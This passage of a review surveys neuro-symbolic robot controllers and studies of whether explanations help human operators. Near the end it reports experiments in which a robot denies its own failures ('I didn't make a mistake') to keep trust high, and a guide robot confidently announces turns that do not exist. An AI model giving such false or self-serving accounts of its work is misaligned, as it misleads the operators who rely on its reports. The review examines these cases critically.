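Engineers can build rules into the controller instead of extracting them from a trained network. In a neuro-symbolic controller, explicit rules or a plan determine the robot's next step, while neural networks process the camera images and control the movements. A log of these steps records the controller's own calculation, so it can't differ from that calculation as a surrogate model can. The log's usefulness to an operator depends on how much of the robot's behaviour the symbolic part determines.

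### Perceive, reason and act

Most hybrid controllers work in three stages. Neural networks turn camera images into predicates, such as "the gripper is empty". Rules or a planner use these predicates to choose the next step. A learned skill or a conventional motion planner then moves the arm.

A planner needs to know what must be true before each kind of step (its preconditions) and what the step changes (its effects). Engineers often write these in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The grocery robot could manage with three kinds of step:

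- Pick up an item. This requires an empty gripper and nothing blocking the item. Afterwards the gripper holds the item, which no longer blocks anything.
- Set an item aside. This requires the gripper to hold the item. Afterwards the gripper is empty.
- Put an item in the basket. This also requires the gripper to hold the item. Afterwards the item is in the basket and the gripper is empty.

Suppose someone asks for the milk while the ketchup stands in front of it. The goal is "the milk is in the basket". For that the gripper has to hold the milk, and it can't pick up the milk while something blocks it, so the planner moves the ketchup first. The operator might see this log:

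| Time | Facts taken as true | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gripper empty; ketchup blocks milk | Pick up ketchup |
| 4 s | Gripper holds ketchup | Set ketchup aside |
| 8 s | Gripper empty; nothing blocks milk | Pick up milk |
| 12 s | Gripper holds milk | Put milk in basket |
| 16 s | Milk in basket; gripper empty | Stop |

A supervisor who asked for milk and sees the arm reach for the ketchup would normally press the stop button, but the first line of the log gives a reason to wait. With a VLA, the same reach could be the start of a detour or one of the failures found in the instruction-swap tests, and a heat map might highlight the ketchup in both cases.

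No rule mentions the mat, so its colour can't directly change which step comes next. It can still affect the network that decides whether the ketchup blocks the milk, and the skill that moves the arm. If that network is wrong and the ketchup is well to one side, the log looks the same as it would if the ketchup were blocking the milk.

### A plan on top of a VLA

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a VLA to move the arm, but adds a plan. A fixed grammar splits the instruction into steps based on seven verbs: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. For example, "Put the milk in the basket" becomes "pick up the milk" and "place the milk in the basket". A pointer marks the current step, and the VLA receives the full instruction and the wording of that step.

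The pointer advances only after a minimum time, and only if a small neural classifier and a symbolic gate both indicate that the step is complete. For a pick, the gate requires that the last gripper command was "close" and that the fingers are still some distance apart, which suggests something is between them. For a place, the gripper must have held something during the step and then opened. Steps that don't involve gripping depend on the classifier alone.

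The gate therefore checks that the gripper holds something, but not what it holds. If the arm picks up the ketchup instead of the milk, the gate opens, and the log may show "pick up the milk" as complete. The classifier also uses information from the images, so it could still hold the pointer back, but it learned from demonstration segments in which people presumably picked up the right item. The pointer also never moves backwards. If the milk slips out on the way to the basket, the robot stays on the "place" step, and opening the empty gripper satisfies the gate because the gripper held something earlier in that step.

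Zhu and colleagues measured how well the pointer tracked progress in simulation. With the gate, the simulator confirmed 68.2% of the pointer's advances within three action chunks, compared with 23.2% without it. Even so, nearly a third of the "step complete" entries in such a log would be wrong or appear well before the step was finished.

On a real arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, and the same VLA without the additions succeeded in 40. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the plan can't explain all of it, because success also rose by 20 percentage points on tasks that only involved picking something up. Zhu and colleagues prove that with a one-step plan, NS-VLA behaves exactly like a plain VLA with the same weights, so the gain on these tasks must come from differences in training or from chance (there were only 30 trials per policy).

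A simulation experiment also suggests that training matters more than the plan. On long tasks, removing the plan and pointer while the robot was running lowered the success rate only from 40.6% to 38.0%. The policy may therefore depend little on the name of the current step. If so, the step shown on the operator's screen explains little about the robot's movement.

In one published example, the instruction "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" produced a plan with three steps. A reworded version that ended by asking the robot to make sure the drawer was closed produced only a pick step and a place step. The robot still completed the task, so it apparently closed the drawer even though the plan had no separate step for it. A swap test on the wording of the current step would show how closely the arm follows the plan.

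### Behaviour trees written by a model

A behaviour tree makes the whole controller readable before the robot moves. Its leaves are actions, such as "close the gripper", and conditions, such as "the milk is in the gripper". The robot runs through the tree many times a second, and each node returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node works through its branches in order and stops if one fails. A selector node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. If the milk slips out, a selector with the branches "the milk is in the gripper" and "fetch the milk" therefore sends the arm back for it. NS-VLA can't do this because its pointer only moves forward through the plan.

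In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to write such trees from a camera image, an instruction and a list of four actions and four conditions. All 10,000 training scenes came from a simulator, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the instructions and example trees. The trained model takes about a minute to write a tree, which the robot then runs without using the model again.

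On 20 requests similar to the training tasks, all the trees worked, and trees from the model ran on two makes of arm. However, a separate system supplied the names and positions of the objects, so the model didn't have to locate anything. The trees are also fairly long for simple jobs such as stacking one block on another, with an average of 23 leaves and a depth of six levels.

Someone who reads a tree carefully can find a mistake before the arm moves, which isn't possible with the weights of a VLA. The model made such mistakes on unfamiliar requests. When asked to switch the positions of two cylinders, it wrote a tree that put the green one where the yellow one already stood. When the researchers replaced the gripper with a suction tool in the model's instructions, the tree turned on the suction while the arm was still in its home position. Adami and colleagues checked their trees by hand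 and have no automatic way to prove that a tree is safe.

In a third case, they asked for a black object to go on top of a white one in a scene that contained neither. The model invented a black cylinder and a white cube and wrote a grammatically correct tree. Adami and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the check "the gripper is at the black cylinder" will fail and the tree will stop. But that check also fails at the start of every normal movement, before the arm reaches its target, so the movement command itself must be built not to run without a position for the object.

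### Task graphs with a memory

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a task graph for jobs that take many steps and involve a person, such as clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments. Each node holds an instruction, the person or robot responsible for it, and conditions that a camera can check. An append-only memory records each decision and the visual evidence for it. In the paper's example, the robot uncovers a marked board and a person sprays it. Once the cameras detect the spray, the graph allows the robot to start wiping.

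A failure analyst could use such a memory to find the image that led the system to treat the board as sprayed, but the graph and memory are only a design so far. Chavan and colleagues tested two versions of the part that shows the robot where to put an instrument. The first draws a magenta ring on the camera image, and the second trains the VLA's attention to fall on the right spot. Each version succeeded in all 25 of its trials. Without the ring, the first version succeeded in 20 of 25, and in all five failures the robot put the instrument in the wrong container.

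This comparison provides no evidence about the symbolic layer, because the instruction in the first version referred only to the "highlighted" container. Without a ring, the policy could not identify that container, and its 5 correct placements out of 10 are what guessing between two containers would produce. But removing the ring did change where the instruments went, which shows that the policy uses the ring an operator sees on the screen.

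### The Price Is Not Right

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), from Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University, offers the most direct comparison with VLAs. In simulation, robots played Towers of Hanoi with blocks, moving a tower from one platform to another without ever putting a larger block on a smaller one. The hybrid learned the rules from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, each labelled by people with the step it showed. A standard planner chose the moves, a detector located the blocks, and small networks carried out each move. The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of π0 on 300 longer demonstrations. One received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received the correct next step from a planner.

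| Measure | Hybrid | π0, one command | π0, guided by planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move, success | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks, success | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (not in training), success | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Fine-tuning π0 used about 19 kilowatt-hours, while training the hybrid used about 0.25. The π0 figure excludes the model's original training, so the full gap is larger.

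The success rates are less clear evidence for symbolic planning. Three blocks take seven moves. If each move succeeds independently 87% of the time, all seven succeed in 0.87⁷ ≈ 38% of games, close to the 34% that π0 achieved with one command. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%, compared with 95% in the experiment. More accurate individual moves could therefore explain most of the difference on three blocks, which fits Duggan and colleagues' observation that π0 failed mainly because it missed its grasps and target positions. The planner mattered more with four blocks, where the hybrid could work out a sequence it had never seen.

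Adding a planner to a VLA gives operators a plan to read, but the robot may not follow it. In the four-block game, the planner added to π0 correctly instructed it to put the first block on the middle platform, but the arm headed for the right-hand platform, where that block goes in the three-block game. A log of the plan would not have revealed the error, because it would have shown "middle" throughout. The hybrid's skills are less prone to this error because they receive only the positions, relative to the gripper, of the blocks relevant to the current step.

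The game also suits a planner unusually well. Its rules are explicit, and a person specified the starting and goal states, so the hybrid didn't have to infer those states from an image or a request, which is the hardest part of the grocery task. π0 may also do better with different training settings, although Duggan and colleagues argue that the energy difference would largely remain.

Planning can also save energy in a system that still uses a VLA. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses classical planning for some of the VLA's steps. On a real robot, this reduced the average energy per successful trial by 29.1% with the VLA π0.5 and by 52.4% with the VLA MolmoAct2. Failed trials were excluded from these averages.

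### Earlier hybrids in games

Earlier hybrids played video games. INSIGHT learned to find objects on the screen and to choose its moves with a formula over their coordinates. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, report that it matched a purely neural player on nine Atari games. In Pong, the explanation of one move showed that the move depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, apparently because the opponent always plays the same way. This spurious cue would stop working against a different opponent. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 put the formulas into words, and found that one explanation misdescribed the motion of the player's own paddle.

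BlendRL, from the same year, runs rules and a neural network side by side. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, mix the action probabilities from the two with a weight β, which depends on the situation:

π = β × π_neural + (1 − β) × π_logic

Suppose the rules give "climb" a probability of 0.8, the network gives it 0.1, and the network's weight β is 0.9. The final probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, so the player will probably do something else, even though the readable rule for climbing applies. In the game Kangaroo, β rises when a monkey or a falling coconut is close. The readable rules therefore have the least influence in dangerous moments, when an operator would most want an explanation. The rules that set β are also readable, so a display could at least show when the network has more weight than the rules.

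### What the log leaves out

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that this kind of explanation is faithful to the explicit symbolic computation, but doesn't by itself explain how the network produced its symbols. In the grocery log, "pick up ketchup" did follow from "ketchup blocks milk", but the log doesn't show why the network output "ketchup blocks milk", or why the arm approached the bottle from the left.

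A predicate may not mean what its name suggests. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If it learns only from whether it should stop, it may represent pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same decision. It drives correctly until someone reuses the predicates in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. A grocery robot that learned its predicates only from which item ended up in the basket could make the same kind of mistake. Its log might look right even if its predicate "someone asked for milk" depended on the grey mat.

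Even well-defined predicates are sometimes wrong, and a log that relies on more of them is more likely to contain an error. If a log relies on ten independent predicate checks that are each 97% accurate, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%. At 99% accuracy the chance is still about 10%, and reducing it to 1% requires about 99.9% accuracy.

In practice the checks aren't independent. If a network wrongly concludes that the gripper holds the milk, it will probably also conclude that the gripper isn't empty. If all ten checks always failed together, the chance of a false fact would be only 3%. Errors that occur together are harder to notice, though, because the false facts agree with one another. The 26% is the chance of an error in the log, not of a failed task, because not every false fact changes the plan.

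Reported failures suggest that predicates are a weak point. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) found that vision-language models were very reliable at listing the objects in a scene but much worse at identifying the relations between them. Errors in the list also carried over into the relations. *UniPlan* (2026), a planning system for mobile robots, failed in about 16% of cases, most often because it misread the state of an object it had correctly identified (7.49% of cases). *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) lists two failures that would be especially misleading in a log: detecting objects that don't exist, and successfully carrying out a plan for the wrong goal.

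The entry "step complete" also needs checking. *Guardian* (2025), a vision-language model that detects failures, recognised 91% of successful movements but only 76% of failed ones. If 10 of every 100 steps failed, the model would catch about eight failures, miss two, and raise about eight false alarms. About half of its alarms would be false, and a supervisor might soon start to ignore them.

### The cost of naming things

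Someone has to choose the predicates and steps, and a planner can't account for anything they leave out. Without the predicate "blocks", the grocery robot would reach straight for the milk and knock over the ketchup. Some skills are also hard to put into words. "The bag is in the gripper" is a usable predicate, but nobody can easily write down how firmly to squeeze a half-empty bag of frozen peas. Shindo and colleagues similarly consider quick, subtle movements difficult or even impossible to express in symbolic systems.

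Rule sets become harder to read as they cover more. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compares two rule-based players of Seaquest, a submarine game. The older one, NUDGE, uses rules to choose individual button presses. It needs 16 rules containing 46 predicates, and an average decision takes more than 23 checks. The paper's own system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose between skills such as "rescue divers" and "surface", and each skill is a neural network. NEXUS needs two to four rules and about three checks per decision.

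Most of the complexity is now inside the skills, as Emunds and colleagues make clear. A reader can trace why NEXUS chose to surface and look up what reward the surfacing skill was meant to earn, but can't read how the skill moves the submarine. This division may suit a live supervisor, for whom the choice of item matters more than the angle of the elbow. An analyst investigating a dropped bottle would need to know about the movement, and would have to use the methods for explaining networks.

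### Letting models supply the predicates

One way to avoid the work of writing predicates is to have the robot invent them. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that has skills but no predicates. The robot tries its skills in various orders and records which attempts succeed. When a success and a failure look the same under the existing predicates, the system prompts a foundation model for a new predicate that distinguishes them. For example, if the robot picked up the milk once but failed when the ketchup was in front of it, the new predicate might be "the item is blocked". The system keeps the predicate only if it helps to explain the other recorded attempts.

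This produces predicates with readable names and reduces the risk that an engineer forgets one. However, a foundation model also decides from the images whether each predicate is true, and how it reaches that judgement still needs to be explained.

Another solution is to have the model supply fewer facts. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model supplies only the few facts that the current task requires, and a planner does the rest. The method completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, both household simulators. Using fewer facts also makes the log more reliable. If each fact is checked independently with 97% accuracy, going from ten facts to three lowers the chance that at least one is false from 26% to about 9%.

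A system can also track its uncertainty. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a robot with a radio behind its gripper. The vision-language model wrongly classifies the robot as holding a book, so the robot goes to the shelf and detects the mistake only when it gets there. If the planner receives a probability instead of a plain "true", it can have the robot look again before setting off. A log entry such as "gripper holds book: 60%" would also show the operator which line to doubt, provided that the model's 60% estimates are right about 60% of the time.

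Probes can also read predicates from a VLA's internal layers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, recovered object and action states from most layers of OpenVLA with over 90% accuracy and used them to monitor the robot live. This adds a readable status display to an existing policy, but as with any probe, the policy may not use the information displayed.

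An operator can correct a predicate, which isn't possible with a heat map. Marra and colleagues list such corrections among the ways to keep a system's symbols consistent with what people mean by them. If the log shows "ketchup blocks milk" and the operator can see that the way is clear, changing that entry to false makes the planner remove the detour. The correction reliably changes the plan, but whether the arm follows it depends on the skill that carries it out.

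### Who has read the logs

Researchers often give readability as a reason for building hybrids, but the studies of these systems offer little evidence that people understand them better:

| System | Basis for calling it readable |
|---|---|
| NS-VLA (Zhu and colleagues) | Asserted. They describe the plan as human-readable and each change of step as auditable. |
| Behaviour trees (Adami and colleagues) | Asserted. The researchers checked the trees themselves. |
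| Task graphs (Chavan and colleagues) | Untested. The full system hasn't yet run from start to finish. |
| Hanoi planner (Duggan and colleagues) | Asserted. The experiments measured success and energy. |
| INSIGHT (Luo and colleagues) | Asserted, with examples. They leave measuring the quality of the explanations to future work. |
| BlendRL (Shindo and colleagues) | Asserted, with printed rules. |
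| NEXUS (Emunds and colleagues) | Counts of rules and checks. They leave a user study to future work. |

The predicate counts for NEXUS are the closest thing to a measurement. Emunds and colleagues point out that three or four predicates are well within the limits of working memory. But the counts don't measure whether readers know what each predicate means, such as how near an enemy must be for "enemy close by" to be true.

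## Measuring whether explanations help operators

To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to give them a decision with a known right answer and include a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation. Few such experiments have been done, and most used video games or simulated robots. Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the robot, but a high rating doesn't mean they rely on it at the right moments.

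### Setting up a test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a heat map helps the live supervisor of the grocery robot. They could proceed as follows:

1. Record 100 runs on video, including 20 in which the arm goes for the wrong item.
2. Assign participants at random to three groups. One sees only the video, one also sees the real heat map, and one sees a false map that looks just as good but always highlights the requested item.
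3. In some runs, pause the video as the arm starts to move and ask which item it will reach.
4. In the other runs, let the video play and record whether and when the participant presses a stop button.
5. After each decision, ask how sure the participant is.

If the stop button were available in all 100 runs, the average results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Stopped, out of 20 wrong reaches | Stopped, out of 80 right reaches | Correct decisions |
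|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 12 | 8 | 84% |
| Real heat map | 17 | 8 | 89% |
| False heat map | 7 | 3 | 84% |

The false map makes people miss 13 wrong reaches instead of 8, but the share of correct decisions stays the same because they also raise fewer false alarms. A study therefore has to report misses and false alarms separately. It also needs the group with the false map because, if that group did as well as the group with the real map, the benefit couldn't come from what the map shows. In that case, people may simply be watching more closely because there is something extra on the screen.

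Time matters because an explanation that takes five seconds to read comes too late for a supervisor who must act within two. Confidence also matters, since people act on it. A common way to score confidence is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If two supervisors are both right 60% of the time, the one who is always 90% sure scores 0.33 and the one who is always 60% sure scores 0.24. An explanation that makes people more confident without making them more accurate worsens this score.

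Analysts and approvers need different test tasks. For analysts, researchers can plant a fault, for example by training the policy on demonstrations in which the mat always matches the request, and see who finds it and whether the proposed repair works. Approvers can estimate how often the robot will take the wrong item under new conditions, and researchers can then compare the estimate with the measured rate.

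Such studies need more people than most have had. If each person makes one decision, a study needs about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% correct. Asking each person for many decisions reduces that number, but less than proportionally, because the same person's answers tend to be similar. Participants are also probably more alert than a supervisor whose robot fails once a week, because they know they are in a test and because a fifth of the runs fail.

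### Which scenes people see

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 133 people recruited online watched videos of three neural networks playing a version of Pac-Man. One network had trained on the normal score, one only on eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants had to describe each network's strategy, pick out the objects that mattered most to it, and choose which of two networks should play for them. The researchers hid the game score and paid a bonus for correct answers.

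The videos were of four kinds. Two kinds showed moments drawn at random from recorded play, and the other two showed moments that a program had selected as important and different from one another. The program measured importance much as VIPER weights states, but it used the gap in expected reward between the best and second-best actions rather than between the best and worst. In each pair, one kind also had a saliency map laid over the game in green.

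| Video | Chose the better network | Score for picking important objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random moments with saliency map | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important moments with saliency map | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random moments without a map did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Seeing important moments clearly helped. The maps had mixed effects, none of them statistically significant. They may have helped people choose between networks when the moments were random (p = 0.062) and improved written descriptions of the strategy when the moments were important (p = 0.088).

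Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot studies, some people mistook widely spread attention for a sign of a good network because it seemed to consider more information, when the network hadn't yet learned what mattered. The 17 people with a background in AI did better at choosing between networks when they had maps, but there were only four or five of them per group, so this only weakly suggests that people need training to use the maps. Huber and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people had to predict a game player's next action, and neither found a clear advantage for saliency maps.

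An approver could apply the main result by choosing test videos carefully. But the program that selects the videos needs estimates of future reward, as VIPER does, and a VLA trained by imitation doesn't have them. The program also can't select a video of a request for milk on a blue mat if nobody recorded one.

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, published in 2025, asked people directly what a simulated robot would do. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes changed its actions. Some versions had a safety mechanism. The 270 participants, who were students and people recruited online, saw one of three explanations:

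- the estimated reward and risk at single moments,
- a graph that grouped the robot's situations and showed how its actions led from one to another, or
- xSRL, which is the same kind of graph with reward and risk added.

They then answered questions about what the robot would do in a risky situation, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, robots without safety mechanism | Correct answers, robots with safety mechanism |
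|---|---|---|
| Single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with reward and risk (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped more than numbers for single moments. Adding reward and risk to the graph made no difference for the unprotected robots and less than four points' difference for the protected ones. With 90 people per explanation, that difference could easily be chance. The published figures for the plain graph are also inconsistent. Its results for the three safety mechanisms average 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

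The study had no group that answered without an explanation, so it can't show how much any of the explanations helped. Participants had also watched videos of the robot succeeding and failing, and may have learned as much from those as from the graph. That would explain why, for robots with a safety mechanism, people answered 77% of the questions correctly even though xSRL's graph predicted the actual action only 32% to 34% of the time.

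### Reading a display is not predicting a robot

*Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) showed 24 people a simulated mobile robot in virtual reality. The robot's policy took in 15 distance readings from a laser scanner and the position of its goal. The researchers scored each distance reading by the gradient of the robot's forward speed and projected the scores onto the furniture, giving objects with high scores thick white outlines. In some runs, participants also saw the laser beams. Each run stopped after three seconds, and participants ranked five objects by importance to the robot.

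The outlines improved the rankings' agreement with the correct order from 0.42 to 0.52 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order. For five objects without ties, these values correspond to about 7.1 and 7.6 of the ten pairs in the right order. The gain was statistically significant but small. People did fairly well even without outlines, probably by ranking objects higher if they were close to the robot or in its way.

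The "correct" order came from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines, so the study shows that people can partly read the display, but not that they understand what drives the robot. Testing their understanding would have required removing or moving each object and measuring how much the robot's speed changed, as in the tests of heat maps. The outlines also leave out the sign of each score. Two objects can have the same outline even if a larger distance to one would speed the robot up and a larger distance to the other would slow it down, and someone predicting the robot's next movement needs to know which is which.

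*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement with people's opinions. Its method, Concept-PPO, trains a game-playing network to mark objects in colour as human annotators would. Thirty people recruited online first said which objects they considered important in a game, then watched videos of four kinds of explanation and said what each network seemed to focus on. The score was the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, counting only objects that more than half the participants had chosen.

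In the tank game BattleZone, most participants considered the radar, the crosshair and the enemy important. Most thought Concept-PPO focused on two of these, the radar and the enemy, so it scored 2/3. It scored a perfect 1 in the other two games, and more than 70% of participants preferred it in all three.

This measures plausibility, so it can penalise a faithful explanation. In Pong, 68% of participants saw that a perturbation map highlighted the score display, but only 11% considered the display important when playing. The map lost points for this mismatch, but it was a useful warning if the network did rely on the score display, as the agent in Atrey and colleagues' Amidar experiment did. The final question was also biased towards Concept-PPO, because participants had to choose the explanation that best matched their opinion and best linked the highlighted regions to named objects, and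 Concept-PPO had been trained to do both.

None of these tasks required participants to predict what the robot or game player would do next. Participants could do well by reading the explanation correctly even if it misdescribed the network, as could the people in the ReShap study who only had to follow a decision tree.

### Teaching people to predict

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) used a better test of prediction. Participants watched demonstrations of simulated robots on a small grid, then drew the whole path the robot would take on a new grid. In one task, a taxi had to deliver a package and decide whether a detour around mud was worth the extra steps. The mud appeared as yellow squares so that participants wouldn't rely on what they already knew about mud.

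Narayan counted the paths that participants got exactly right and also measured regret, the difference in total reward between the robot's best path and the participant's. If the best path loses 7 points and the participant's loses 9, the regret is 2. Unlike a count of correct paths, regret distinguishes a near miss from a complete misunderstanding. Narayan also gave a second test 24 to 36 hours later. A delayed test makes sense for operators too, because they have to remember on one shift what they learned on another.

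The study compared three ways of practising. One group predicted paths, a second also explained its predictions in writing, and a third saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then drew the correct path. Mathematics teachers have had success with such erroneous examples. All three groups received feedback on their mistakes.

The study did not support any of the six hypotheses. How people practised had no significant effect on right answers or regret in either test, on how much they felt they had learned, or on how hard they found it. Between the two tests, the groups that wrote explanations improved slightly while the other group got slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as better retention, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.59 for right answers and 0.23 for regret). Only 30 of the 39 participants returned for the second test. The group that only explained its predictions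 lost 5 of its 13 members, while the group that only predicted lost 2 of 14, so the comparison may partly reflect who came back.

The written explanations suggest what a good explanation might contain. Most of the writers reasoned mainly about penalties and trade-offs, such as the penalty for crossing mud, and they generally predicted paths better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. It isn't clear whether this reasoning improved their predictions or whether people who were better at the task tended to reason this way.

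### Why ratings can't replace these tests

Questionnaires are easier to run than prediction tests, but the two often give different results. In de Heuvel and colleagues' study, showing only the laser beams raised people's rating of how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7, and showing only the outlines gave the same rating. Yet the beams had no significant effect on how well people ranked the objects. In Narayan's pilot runs, participants often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed, although a question that corrects a mistake should teach them more.

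*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents TOROS, a 26-item questionnaire on how explainable, predictable and hard to read a robot seems. The work involved 1,223 participants and produced versions in English, German and Italian. TOROS is more reliable than a single question such as "Is the robot predictable?", but it still measures perceived transparency. People could rate a robot as highly predictable because it always appears to reach for the right item, yet fail to predict its mistakes.

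Trust ratings have the same problem. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help. In one group, the robot wrote only "I'm busy." In the other, it explained that it first had to help someone leave the building. Average trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to 4.3 without the explanation and 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it.

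The explanation was true, but the players couldn't see the person the robot was helping. The same sentence from a robot stuck in a corridor would presumably have restored just as much trust. An operator deciding whether to wait for the robot or send someone else needs to tell these cases apart.

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested a real four-legged robot that led people along a hallway by a handle. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other 10 wore eye masks. A language model generated spoken phrases of up to eight words describing the detected obstacles and, in two of the three versions, the planned route. After each walk, participants rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.949.

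Some of this agreement probably arose because the same people filled in both questionnaires right after the same walk, and both asked about the quality of the information. The ratings also didn't reflect accuracy. In the two versions that included the route, the robot sometimes announced nonexistent turns, yet one of these versions had the highest average ratings for both trust and satisfaction, ahead of the version that mentioned only obstacles. At least one participant did notice a mismatch and was less satisfied as a result.

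The two blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite phrasing made them feel comfortable or safe, and one said that the robot "wasn't guessing". But a language model can describe a turn that isn't there just as confidently as a real one. Testing whether the phrases helped would have required asking people which way the robot was about to turn, or counting how often they stumbled or bumped into something, with and without explanations.

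### When people rely on the robot too much

Over-reliance means following or using a system when doing so leads to a worse result, so researchers can measure it only if they know which choice was better. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants could let a simulated hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by remote control. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery earned 30. The robot succeeded 75% of the time.

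On average, sending the robot alone therefore earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half of what a manual delivery earned. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match manual delivery. The points didn't account for the time and effort of steering, but participants were told to earn as many points as possible. By that standard, people who usually sent the robot alone were relying on it too much.

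After each failure, the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial such as "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery." The researchers used the choices of 16 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. When trust was high, people sent the robot alone every time for simple deliveries and 91% of the time for complex ones. When trust was low, they did so about half the time.

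| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denials were the best way to keep trust high, so they were also the most likely to keep people sending the robot, which lost them points. The chance that trust stays high through three failures, with no recovery in between, is 0.88³ ≈ 68% with denials and 0.74³ ≈ 41% with long explanations. Long explanations were better at restoring trust in people who had already lost it, but in this task that would also have led them to send the robot more often.

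The estimates are uncertain because the 16 participants, with 60 deliveries each, saw at most about 240 failures in total, or around 60 per message if all four messages were equally common. The study also had no condition in which the robot stayed silent after a failure. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. But their participants apparently could not check whether a message was true, and an operator who sees only a message on a screen may not be able to either.

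The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from Shefin and colleagues, who also asked participants which of two robots was safer when only one had a safety mechanism. For one of the three mechanisms tested, 83% of the people who saw the plain graph chose correctly, compared with 40% of those who saw numbers for single moments. With 30 people per group, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Broader explanations can therefore help people decide which robot to rely on, but for the other two mechanisms the type of explanation made little difference.

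The group that chose correctly only 40% of the time had correctly answered 74% of the questions about that protected robot's behaviour. Understanding a robot well enough to answer questions about it evidently didn't ensure that people made the right choice about using it, so researchers have to test the decision itself.

These results don't settle whether explanations generally cause over-reliance. Neither study included a group that received no explanation or message, and neither paired a faulty movement with a convincing but false explanation to see who would miss the fault. That combination is the most worrying one for an operator watching a VLA, and a caption that merely repeats the instruction would produce it.

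### Real robots and trained operators

Only one of these eight experiments used a real robot, and none used trained operators:

| Study | Participants | Robot | Main measure | Comparison without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 133, online | Game player | Choosing the better network, picking important objects | Yes, for saliency maps |
| De Heuvel and colleagues | 24 | Simulated, in virtual reality | Ranking objects | Yes |
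| Shefin and colleagues | 270, students and online | Simulated | Questions about behaviour, choosing the safer robot | No |
| Ji and colleagues | 30, online | Game player | Agreement with people's opinions, preference | No |
| Narayan | 39, online | Simulated, on a grid | Predicting paths | No, all groups saw demonstrations |
| Webb and colleagues | 38, in person and online | Game character | Trust ratings | Yes, "I'm busy" |
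| Mangalindan and colleagues | 16, online | Simulated | Sending or steering the robot | No |
| Young and colleagues | 12 | Real, four-legged | Trust and satisfaction ratings | No |

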